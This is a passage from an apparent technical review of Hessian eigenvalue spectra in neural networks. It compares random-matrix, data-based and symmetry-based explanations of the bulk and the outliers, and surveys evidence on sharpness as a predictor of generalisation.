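For phase retrieval with a single hidden unit, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, compared with 0.5 for the best spectral method. Simulations in up to 4,000 dimensions match the prediction well. The theory also accounts for a form of grokking, in which test performance improves long after training performance. At 17.5 examples per dimension, the network first overfitted and later aligned with the hidden direction. The delay grows closer to the threshold, because the outlier is closer to the bulk. Montanari and Wang prove that the transition occurs in the Hessian, but they support its link to the later stages of training with a heuristic argument and simulations.

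Both papers give good evidence that signals in neural networks can produce eigenvalues outside a noisy bulk. But the outliers they study lie at the lower edge and correspond to directions in which the loss can still fall. The outliers measured in trained classifiers are large and positive, so these results do not directly explain them.

### Measured bulks that fit neither law

*Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that in a small random network, with 20 units per layer and 160 examples, the two parts of the Hessian deviate only slightly from the Marchenko–Pastur and semicircle laws. In larger networks trained on images, the deviations are severe.

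The power law that Papyan found in the R of a VGG11 is almost perfectly symmetric about zero, as the semicircle law predicts, but its shape is completely different. His exponent of −2.7, fitted to part of the spectrum, means that the density drops about 500-fold when |λ| grows tenfold, and his alternative estimate of −2.2 gives a drop of about 160-fold. Between 1% and 10% of its radius, a semicircle's density drops by only 0.5%. Papyan concludes that neither the semicircle nor any other classical random-matrix law can produce this spectrum. A power law also has no natural edge. If it continued indefinitely, both Pennington and Bahri's threshold for negative eigenvalues and the sharp condition for a signal to escape would disappear.

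In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, Granziol (2020) tested both laws on a VGG-16 and a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Neither law fitted, even when he allowed for outliers. With more parameters than examples, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a gap between the zero eigenvalues and the rest of G's spectrum, but the measured eigenvalues were concentrated near zero with no gap. R had a sharp peak at zero and, unlike in Papyan's measurements, some small outliers. Granziol argues that finite size cannot explain the mismatch, because matrices with about ten million rows should be very close to their limiting laws.

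The misfit also affects conclusions about training. In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues modelled the loss as a spin glass, a disordered magnetic system, and concluded that local minima in large networks have losses close to the global minimum. Their argument relies on the fact that the extreme eigenvalues of Gaussian random matrices almost never fall far outside the semicircle. Granziol shows that a few outliers are enough to invalidate this argument.

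He proposes two other kinds of random matrix. One is a product of several random matrices, which would reflect a network's layers. Its spectrum has a sharp peak at zero. He reports an excellent fit to R using a density proportional to |λ|^(−2 + 2/l) for l matrices. But this formula describes the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric product, while R is symmetric and has real eigenvalues. The exponent also never goes below −2, so the formula could not produce either of Papyan's estimates.

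Granziol's other proposal is a random matrix with most entries set to zero, whose spectrum also has a peak at zero and long tails. In sampled rows of the VGG-16 Hessian, about 84% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁶, but only 8% were below 10⁻⁸, the limit of numerical precision. He concludes that sparsity matters but cannot determine the spectrum by itself.

Training cannot be the only cause of the misfit, since Sagun and colleagues also saw eigenvalues concentrate near zero at random starting weights. The same pattern appears in very small networks, where laws for very large matrices do not apply well.

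### Theories with weaker assumptions

One reply is that random matrix theory never promised the right overall shape. Physicists have long used it to describe the energy levels of atomic nuclei, whose overall density is not a semicircle either. It correctly predicts the spacing between neighbouring levels. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, tested whether the same holds for neural networks. They computed exact Hessians for several small models, the largest with 20,060 parameters, and rescaled the eigenvalues so that the average spacing was 1. For random symmetric matrices, a spacing s then has density close to

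(πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

The random-matrix formula is near zero for small spacings s because the eigenvalues repel one another. Only 0.8% of spacings should be below 0.1, against 9.5% for independent eigenvalues. The networks' spacings agreed with the formula across several architectures, on both image and non-image data. This is evidence of random-matrix behaviour, but weak evidence about the origin of the bulk, because matrices with very different overall spectra have the same distribution of spacings.

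Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, use this kind of universality to predict how outliers move. They write the Hessian on a batch of b examples as the true Hessian plus a noise matrix that shrinks as b grows. The noise can have almost any bulk shape, but its eigenvectors must be spread evenly over all directions. In the special case of semicircle noise whose radius is σ for one example and shrinks as 1/√b, an eigenvalue θ of the true Hessian appears at about

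θ + σ²/(4bθ)

With θ = 10 and σ = 80, for example, the outlier is 12.5 for a batch size of 64 and 10.6 for a batch size of 256. The top eigenvalue therefore depends on the batch size even when the weights do not change.

They tested a more general formula on the five largest eigenvalues of three networks. At initialization it fitted all three extremely well. For a wide residual network, the fit later worsened but was good again by the end of training. For a VGG16, it was reasonable until about epoch 225 of 300 and had failed almost completely by the end. For a small fully connected network, it was already poor after one epoch. The good fits are less impressive because each fit has nine adjustable numbers: the five true eigenvalues, three noise parameters and the power of b. The best power was usually not the 1/2 expected from averaging independent examples.

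The model may fail partly because it assumes that a larger batch only rescales the noise. With 64 images and 100 classes, G has at most 6,336 non-zero eigenvalues, and doubling the batch doubles that limit. A larger batch therefore changes the shape of the noise spectrum as well as its size. The model also assumes that the true Hessian has outliers, so it can predict how far noise moves them but can't explain why they exist.

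Measurements on language models are evidence against sampling noise as the source of the bulk. When Meterez and colleagues increased the sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the spectrum of G in their 168-million-parameter model barely changed. If each token contributed one random gradient, the upper edge would have fallen from about 26 to 5 times the noise variance under the Marchenko–Pastur law. If each token contributed many, sampling noise would have been small at both sample sizes. A random matrix might still describe the bulk of the true Hessian, but something other than the ratio of parameters to samples would have to determine the bulk's width.

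## The explanation from symmetry and depth

A third explanation is that the flat directions come from how a network's parameters encode its function. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and the loss stays constant along any path through such settings. On this view, most directions would be nearly flat even with unlimited data and no noise. Researchers who hold this view disagree about which symmetries matter, because a ReLU network has far too few exact symmetries to account for the bulk.

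### From a symmetry to a zero eigenvalue

In the two-weight model f = abx, multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A very small rescaling of this kind moves the weights in the direction (a, −b), which is the eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue 0 at every minimum.

The general argument takes two steps. Suppose a continuous family of transformations leaves the loss unchanged and moves the weights θ in the direction t(θ). The slope of the loss along t is then zero everywhere, so t(θ)ᵀ∇L(θ) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to θ gives

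Ht + (∂t/∂θ)ᵀ∇L = 0

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so Ht = 0. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) build on this identity in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* and credit it to Kunin and colleagues.

Away from a minimum, the loss can curve along a symmetry direction t. At a = b = 0.5 in the two-weight model, the curvature along (1, −1) is 0.75. The symmetry leaves the network's output unchanged, so the output's gradient has no component along t, and Gt = 0 at every point. All of the curvature along t therefore comes from R.

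The symmetry has to be continuous. Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function, but it moves the parameters to a distant point, so it gives no information about the slope or curvature near the original point.

### Counting the flat directions of a linear network

A linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible N × N matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. M has N² entries, so N² of the N² + NC directions in weight space are flat. The other NC directions correspond to the entries of W₂W₁, since the output depends on the weights only through this product. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, 400 of the 460 directions are flat.

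Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived the exact count for any depth and any layer widths. If the weight matrices have full rank and the loss is squared error,

rank(G) = q(r + C − q)

where r is the rank of the input covariance and q is the smallest of r, C and the hidden widths. The number of training examples enters only through r. Once the examples span the input space, adding more leaves the rank unchanged, whereas the bound of NC in the data explanation keeps growing. The formula also gives the right counts for the two linear networks that exceeded the k² limit of Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto.

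Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved that the rank of the full Hessian is at most 2qM − Lq² + q(r + C), where M is the total number of hidden units and L is the number of weight matrices. In their experiments, the rank equalled this bound. For a network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and ten outputs, which has 5,200 weights, G has rank 640 and the full Hessian has rank 2,440. As training shrinks R, the rank of the full Hessian falls towards 640.

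With ReLU or tanh units, many of the eigenvalues that were exactly zero take tiny non-zero values, but the formula for linear networks still predicts roughly where the bulk begins. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only the number of top eigenvectors given by the formula reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%.

### Symmetries that the nonlinearity breaks

ReLU units preserve only one of these continuous symmetries per hidden unit, which scales the unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down. Kühn and Rosenow's largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units, has 256 such symmetries. Softmax adds another 128, because adding the same number to every output doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Together these account for less than 0.1% of the network's 410,880 directions.

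Kühn and Rosenow propose that the linear network's other flat directions remain approximately flat in the nonlinear network and form the bulk. They call these directions "pseudo-Goldstone modes", a physics term for directions that would be flat but acquire a small stiffness because a symmetry is weakly broken. To introduce the nonlinearity gradually, they use a leaky ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0 and has ordinary ReLU units at ε = 1.

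The first test uses a "teacher" network with random weights to label Gaussian inputs. A "student" with the same weights fits the labels exactly, so its Hessian equals G. A step along a previously flat direction changes the output in proportion to ε. G depends on the square of that change, so the direction's eigenvalue grows as ε². In the network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, almost all the bulk eigenvalues grew as ε² up to ε = 1.

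The breaking is less weak than the name suggests. For this two-layer model, Kühn and Rosenow derive

H = (1 − ε/2)² G_lin + (ε/2)² G_abs

where G_lin belongs to the linear network and G_abs to a network that takes absolute values in place of ReLU. At ε = 1 both terms have weight ¼. They also have equal traces, because taking absolute values changes only the signs of the output's derivatives. Half of the ReLU network's trace therefore comes from the part that breaks the symmetry. Bulk eigenvalues are small mainly because hundreds of directions share that half. A rough calculation puts the average bulk eigenvalue at a tenth of the average over the 60 curved directions of the linear network, with the ratio shrinking roughly as C/N in wider networks.

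Kühn and Rosenow also checked the eigenvectors. They define an eigenvector's overlap as the squared length of its projection onto the linear network's flat subspace, so an overlap of 1 means that it lies entirely in that subspace. A random vector has an overlap of 400/460, or 0.87, on average, so high overlaps in the bulk are only weak evidence. The near-zero overlaps of the 60 directions expected to be steep are more informative. Three further large eigenvalues arose because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the gradients a shared mean. With a second hidden layer, the separation was less clean, and the steep directions had overlaps of about 0.2. Most bulk eigenvalues also departed from the ε² rule before ε reached 1.

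For the CIFAR-10 network, which reached 53% test accuracy, they copied the trained weights into a linear network and kept the softmax. They had rescaled the 100 input directions with the most variance to equal variance and left the others much smaller, so the linear copy has 100 × 9 = 900 curved directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with the linear copy's flat subspace, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. The top 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900-dimensional curved subspace, and the remaining 400,000 covered the other 5%.

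This is good evidence that the steep directions of the ReLU network resemble those of its linear copy, but weaker evidence that they come from symmetry alone. The number 900 depends on rescaling 100 input directions. With the original image variances, the overlap changed smoothly, the eigenvalues had no distinct feature at the 900th, and coverage fell to 88%.

The number of symmetries depends heavily on the number of classes, although Kühn and Rosenow call them "dataset-independent" in a conference abstract. Of the 409,980 flat directions in the linear copy, only 32,768 come from inserting a matrix and its inverse between layers. Another 26,748 are flat because the inputs barely vary along them. The largest group, 350,336, consists of first-layer changes that have no effect on the output because later layers compress 128 hidden values into nine independent outputs. With 1,000 classes, this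 group would disappear, and symmetry would flatten only 6% of the directions.

Kühn and Rosenow expect the mechanism to extend to the fully connected blocks of transformers, but they did not test a transformer. These blocks commonly widen their input fourfold and then narrow it again, and in a linear version of such a block, seven eighths of the directions would be flat. Their convolutional example is a linear network with 201 parameters, in which the edges of the input break 10 of 11 symmetries. The eigenvectors of its 11 smallest eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the symmetry subspace, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.055 with it. This low baseline makes the test more discriminating than one with a baseline near 1, but the test covers only 11 directions.

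### Symmetries of the Hessian instead of the weights

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, argues that symmetries of the weights leave much of the Hessian's structure unexplained. In one regression example, the inputs are Gaussian, the target is the sum of their positive parts, and the model is a three-layer ReLU network with d units in each hidden layer, where d is the input dimension. At a family of global minima, the Hessian has at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues, about half of the total. Exact continuous symmetries explain only 2d of them, or 40 of 440 when d = 20.

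Most of the others arise because, at these minima, the second layer has positive weights and receives non-negative inputs, so its ReLU units never switch off. That part of the network is therefore linear, and the output depends on the last two weight matrices only through their product. This fits Kühn and Rosenow's idea well, since the symmetries of a linear network hold exactly wherever the units behave linearly.

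Arjevani's main tool is an invariance of the Hessian, which is a linear map on weight perturbations that leaves their curvature unchanged. If the map also preserves lengths, it sends each eigenvector to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so it can force eigenvalues to repeat.

A network trained on two Gaussian clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) can have a first layer that weights both input coordinates equally. Swapping the coordinates then leaves the output unchanged. In the derivative of the output, a first-layer perturbation multiplies the input, so swapping the coordinates has the same effect as swapping the columns of the perturbation. The swap also leaves the data distribution unchanged. A perturbation and its column-swapped version therefore have the same curvature when averaged over the data. This holds even if the second-layer weights are lopsided, so the Hessian can be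 symmetric under the swap without all the weights being symmetric.

Arjevani moves to a nearby "reference" setting to expose more invariances. Removing the last layer's two biases leaves 16 parameters, and the Hessian then has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Restoring the biases gives 18 parameters, as in the smallest network that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun measured, and the Hessian then has 12 zeros, one pair and four single eigenvalues. Two of the three pairs have split, and the larger of these has become the two outliers. Training with Adam consistently reached this family of minima.

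With k classes, Arjevani uses k Gaussian clusters in k dimensions, centred at random points on a sphere, and a network without biases whose hidden layers have 2k units. The reference problem uses the nearest set of perpendicular centres instead, which makes all classes equivalent. Only 2k − 1 eigenvalues then stay away from zero as k grows. One of these values is repeated k − 1 times, and returning to the random centres splits it into k − 1 separate outliers. For k = 15, 29 of the 1,800 eigenvalues are away from zero, including 14 outliers.

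The centres are not very close to the perpendicular reference set in this case. If the centres are the rows of a k × k matrix, its singular values range from about 0 to 2 for large k, while those of the perpendicular set all equal 1. In the spectral norm, the difference between the two matrices is therefore about as large as the reference, so general perturbation bounds guarantee little. The computed spectra for k = 15 are better evidence that the structure survives, but they come from weights constructed to give the best possible predictions, so they don't show that training finds such weights.

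### A proof for two-layer networks

An earlier theorem gives the eigenvalues directly. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, study a network that adds up the outputs of k ReLU units, with all output weights fixed at 1. A teacher of the same form, with perpendicular weight vectors, labels the Gaussian inputs. The theorem concerns the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution instead of a sample. With 50 inputs and 50 units, its formulas give these approximate eigenvalues at the global minimum:

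| Eigenvalue | Number |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,225 |
| 0.41 | 1,175 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 12.75 | 49 |
| 7.6 | 1 |
| 13.3 | 1 |

The 51 large eigenvalues make up 2% of the spectrum and just over half of the trace. They grow in proportion to k, while the bulk stays at fixed positive values that are small only in comparison with these outliers. Arjevani and Field say that the bulk concentrates "near zero", but *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) describes it more accurately as lying near "small positive constants".

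The permutations of units and inputs used in the proof force eigenvalues to repeat, but don't force any to be zero. Kühn and Rosenow's counting method still gives the right number of outliers, 51. In a linear version of this network, the output depends only on the 50 column sums of the weight matrix, so 50 directions are curved. The shared mean of the ReLU gradients adds one more.

The 2020 paper also found local minima with almost the same spectrum as the global minimum, although their loss approaches 0.18 instead of zero. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* compares two more families of minima, one that gradient methods find and one that they miss.

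In that 2023 paper, the two families have the same Hessian spectrum to leading order, so the spectrum cannot explain why training reaches only one of them.

### A gap that grows with depth

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what separates the large non-zero eigenvalues from the smaller ones. It studies linear networks with L layers and whitened inputs. The target matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, and in the simplest case the weights start with no component in the unused directions. At the end of training, r² eigenvalues equal L, a second group equal 1, and the rest are zero. Deng and colleagues call the second group the "bulk" and exclude the zeros, whereas other researchers use "bulk" for the mass of eigenvalues near zero.

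The factor L comes from counting the layers that can produce a given change in the output. If the change links an input direction and an output direction that the network already uses, each of the L layers can produce it, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If the input direction is unused, no signal along it gets past the first layer, so only the first layer can produce the change. Likewise, only the last layer can produce a change in an unused output direction. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio between the groups closely matched L.

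The title overstates the result. The second group has (d* + d_L − 2r)r members, where d_L is the number of outputs and d* is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the target has full rank and equally many inputs and outputs, the group is empty and there is no gap at any depth. The gap therefore appears only if the target uses some directions and not others, which is a property of the data, while depth determines the size of the gap. A factor of L is also tiny compared with the range of eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model.

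### The three explanations on the same facts

The bulk persists even when training examples outnumber parameters, which counts against explaining it by the rank bound or by sampling noise. This favours symmetry as an explanation, because the flat directions that symmetry produces in a linear network remain however many examples there are. Papyan's account of the outliers is still consistent with this evidence, since class means do not disappear with more data.

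The expected loss is the extreme case because it has no sampling noise. Arjevani and Field proved that its spectrum can still be strongly uneven. Some random-matrix models draw their randomness from the weights, and these are still possible here.

The Hessian in this theorem can differ from the one that software measures on ReLU networks. The average of max(0, X − w) over a standard normal X has second derivative 0.40 at w = 0. For any single sample, the second derivative is zero except at the kink, so software that averages these second derivatives returns 0 however many samples it uses. Arjevani points out this discrepancy, which affects only R and vanishes at minima where the errors average to zero for every input, including the global minima above.

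Very small networks are the clearest evidence against a purely random-matrix explanation. The rank bound doesn't explain their zero eigenvalues either, because with thousands of examples the bound exceeds the number of parameters. Arjevani derives all 12 zero eigenvalues of the 18-parameter network. Arjevani also proves that in wide networks before training, symmetry in the distribution of random starting weights produces a bulk of eigenvalues near zero, which could explain why Sagun and colleagues saw one at initialization.

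Outlier counts favour the data explanation in classification. For the network that Sagun and colleagues trained on 50 clusters, the linear formula allows about 3,600 non-zero eigenvalues among 5,400 weights, but they counted only about 50 outliers. Symmetry of the parametrisation therefore cannot explain why so few eigenvalues were large. Arjevani's k − 1 outliers match this count, but they depend on the classes being nearly interchangeable, which is a symmetry of the data.

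The data explanation accounts less easily for regression. The analysis of linear networks suggested one outlier for each strong component in the relation between inputs and outputs. A single output allows only one such component, so we would expect one outlier, but Arjevani's single-output example has a number of outliers proportional to d. However, the inputs in this example all have equal variance, and real inputs might produce far fewer large eigenvalues.

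Many of these claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the spectrum. Class means can produce the outliers while approximate symmetries keep most other directions nearly flat. The regular spacing of neighbouring eigenvalues, which random-matrix theory predicts correctly, is compatible with either explanation. The small number of classes also creates many of the symmetries in the CIFAR-10 network, so the data and the parametrisation are not fully separate causes.

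The disagreement is about the size of the small non-zero eigenvalues. None of the symmetry results derives the power laws measured by Papyan and by Meterez and colleagues. Most of these results also concern G, or minima where R is zero, whereas Papyan found that R accounted for most of the bulk in a trained VGG11.

Researchers could separate the remaining candidates by training a fully connected classifier on images reduced to 64 inputs, few enough to compute the exact spectrum, and varying three things independently: the leak ε, the number of examples, and how unequal the input variances are. They would track the eigenvalues of G and R separately, beyond the 576 that the linear formula allows G with ten classes and softmax. Growth as ε² is guaranteed near ε = 0, so the informative range is close to ε = 1. If broken symmetry determines the size of the small eigenvalues of G, they should still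 follow ε² there and barely change with more examples. If sampling noise determines it, their spread should narrow with more examples. If the inputs determine it, equalising the variances should flatten the power law.

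## The case for measuring sharpness by one number

Judging how well a network will do on new data may not require its whole spectrum. A single number is enough if networks with lower values reliably have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Two theoretical arguments predict that such a number exists, although they point to different ones. Experiments on large and small training batches, on thousands of small classifiers and on training methods that avoid sharp minima give partial support. (The top eigenvalue also limits the learning rate at which training is stable, which is a separate reason to measure it.)

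### Flat minima need fewer bits

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the classic argument in *Flat Minima* (1997), after a shorter version in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A small rounding error in the weights raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, so a flat minimum needs fewer digits per weight. According to the principle of minimum description length, the model with the shorter description should do better on new data.

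A network that fits the training data and has a short description probably generalizes, because few networks have descriptions that short. A network that is wrong on 5% of new data has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³, of getting 1,000 random examples all right. Only about a million networks have 20-bit descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them is this bad and still fits all the examples. With 74-bit descriptions, there are too many candidates for this argument to work. The argument also requires choosing the coding scheme before seeing the data.

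Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count the bits by drawing a box around the solution within which the training error stays below a tolerated level, even if all the weights change at once. If Δᵢ is half the length of the box along weight i, describing the weights takes Σ −log₂ Δᵢ bits, up to a constant.

Their boxes have edges parallel to the weight axes, but the link to the Hessian is clearer with edges along its eigenvectors. If the loss may rise by ε, the largest such box has Δᵢ = √(2ε/(Pλᵢ)), and the number of bits is

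½ (log₂ λ₁ + … + log₂ λ_P) + constant = ½ log₂ det H + constant

An eigenvalue of 100 therefore takes 3.3 more bits than an eigenvalue of 1. This supports measuring sharpness by the determinant rather than the trace or the top eigenvalue. The two made-up spectra have nearly equal traces, but the one with every eigenvalue at 0.002 needs about 500,000 more bits than the one with ten eigenvalues of 100, even though its top eigenvalue is 50,000 times smaller. A zero eigenvalue would make the box infinitely long, so the calculation needs a limit on the range of the weights.

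Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks to minimise the training error plus a multiple of the number of bits. In one task, networks learned from 200 noisy points in the plane, where even the best possible classifier is wrong 9.27% of the time. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that error rate, and the new method ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. But the new method also switched off every hidden unit except one, so the gain could come from the smaller network. The theory assumes that good solutions to the underlying problem are not sharp, and that every minimum of the training error lies close to one of them.

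### The trace in the PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory gives a guarantee for a network with random noise added to its weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a simple version. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and ν is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, the expected test loss of the noisy network is at most

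L(θ) + {E[L(θ + ν)] − L(θ)} + 4 √( (‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2N/δ)) / N )

The part in braces is the expected sharpness, the average rise in training loss caused by the noise. The last term falls as σ grows, because weights that tolerate more noise contain less information about the training set.

The trace enters through the Taylor expansion. The gradient term averages to zero, and the quadratic term averages to a multiple of the trace, as in Hutchinson's method:

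E[L(θ + ν)] − L(θ) ≈ ½σ² tr(H)

To second order, the bound depends on the Hessian spectrum only through the sum of its eigenvalues. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses the same approximation for networks that fit the training data exactly.

More noise increases the sharpness term and reduces the last one. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice of σ makes the two together equal to

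3 (‖θ‖² tr(H) / N)^(1/3)

This is the best theoretical case for a scalar, because the guaranteed gap depends on the network only through the product of its squared weight norm and its trace. (Strictly, σ has to come from a list fixed in advance, which adds a small term.)

The guarantee is usually too weak to be informative. The loss cannot exceed 1, but with 50,000 examples and a trace of 2,000, the bound falls below 1 only if ‖θ‖² is less than 0.93. A million weights of size 0.01 give ‖θ‖² = 100 and a bound of 4.8. Such a bound might still rank networks correctly, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

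The trace appears only because the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise can be larger along flat directions, the information term includes a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues, as in the description-length argument. The two arguments share a basic idea but therefore support different sharpness numbers.

The bound also includes the norm of the weights, and Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness is not enough by itself. They trained VGG networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number with random labels. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but those trained with more random labels did worse on new ones. Worst-case sharpness did not track this decline well. Expected sharpness and norm together tracked it better, since at the same expected sharpness, the networks that generalised worse had larger norms.

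Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can change a network's sharpness without changing its function, a problem covered in the next section. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) defend the flat-minimum view with a different scalar, tr(F⁻¹H). F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to its weights. They prove that smooth reparametrisations leave this number unchanged, and report that it tracks generalisation better than the Hessian trace in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

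For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy, however, F equals the Gauss–Newton term G. Wherever the residual term R is zero and G is invertible, tr(F⁻¹H) equals the number of parameters. Any differences in this trace between networks of the same size must therefore come from R or from the approximations in the experiments, which use only the diagonal of F and add a constant to it.

### Large and small batches

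The best-known early experiments compared training with large and small batches. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set, five times each. They measured sharpness as

100 × (largest L(θ + δ) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ))

over all steps δ that change each weight θᵢ by at most 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). The search for the worst step was only approximate, with ten iterations of an optimiser.

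| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
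| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every case, the large-batch solution was less accurate on new data and 9 to 220 times sharper. It was also 12 to 84 times sharper when Keskar and colleagues searched only a random subspace of 100 dimensions, so the difference did not depend on finding one exceptional direction. Still, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the space, which fits the strongly anisotropic spectra of other trained networks.

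Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. To test this, they started large-batch training from weights already trained for some epochs with small batches. After enough of those epochs, the large-batch run reached a flat minimum and good test accuracy.

Two results weaken the case that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. First, the difference in sharpness did not predict how much accuracy was lost. On MNIST a 167-fold difference went with a loss of 0.2 points, while in the AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-100 a 9-fold difference went with a loss of 3.1 points. Second, when Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored images to the training set, large batches did about as well as small ones, and better in two of four networks, even though the sharpness of the large-batch solutions was still between 104 and 469.

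Later work largely removed the accuracy gap. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and built up to that rate gradually at the start of training.

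Sagun and colleagues questioned whether large and small batches lead to separate basins. In 2017 they trained a plain AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, then for another 25,000 steps with batches of 32 at the same learning rate. The loss jumped after the switch, and the network eventually reached slightly better accuracy, as if it had moved to another basin. But they found no barrier in the loss along the straight line between the two end points.

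This is evidence against the idea of escape from a sharp basin, but not against a link between sharpness and generalisation. The loss beyond the two ends of the line still suggested that the large-batch solution was sharper, and a connected set of minima can contain both sharp and flat ones. In the two-weight model, a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 lie on the same curve of zero loss, with top eigenvalues of 2 and 100.01. The absence of a barrier on a straight line is informative, but a barrier would not have proved that the basins were separate, because the loss reaches about 2 midway between these two connected points. The experiment covers only one network, and its small-batch run started from the large-batch solution, whereas Keskar and colleagues compared independent runs.

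### Ranking thousands of networks

Comparing two batch sizes can't separate the effect of sharpness from other effects of batch size. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. Three values of each gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Including repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 generalisation measures. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss couldn't be used to predict which networks generalise better.

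They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the proportion it ranks wrongly. A measure could score well by detecting just one influential setting, such as depth, so they also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings |
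|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Average-case PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along paths) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
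| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best measure depends on how large a relative change to the weights a network can tolerate, in the worst case, before its training error exceeds 10%. Its τ of 0.484 means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. It did well when the networks differed in depth (0.824), learning rate (0.762) or weight decay (0.741), but much less well for width (0.269) and dropout (0.148). For batch size, which Keskar and colleagues had varied, it scored 0.570.

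This is the best broad evidence among these studies for measuring sharpness by one number, but it does not clearly favour any of the usual summaries of the Hessian. All four sharpness measures in the table use finite steps and training error, so they do not directly test the trace or the top eigenvalue. The worst-case measures also did better than the corresponding average-case ones, even though the average-case bound is mathematically tighter.

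Jiang and colleagues also tested whether each measure still helps predict generalisation once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks generalises better. That was more than any other measure they highlight, but it is a small effect if sharpness is supposed to cause differences in generalisation. They studied only fairly small convolutional classifiers on two image datasets. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) later found that each of 24 generalisation measures gave consistently wrong predictions in at least one experimental setting.

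### Training for flatness

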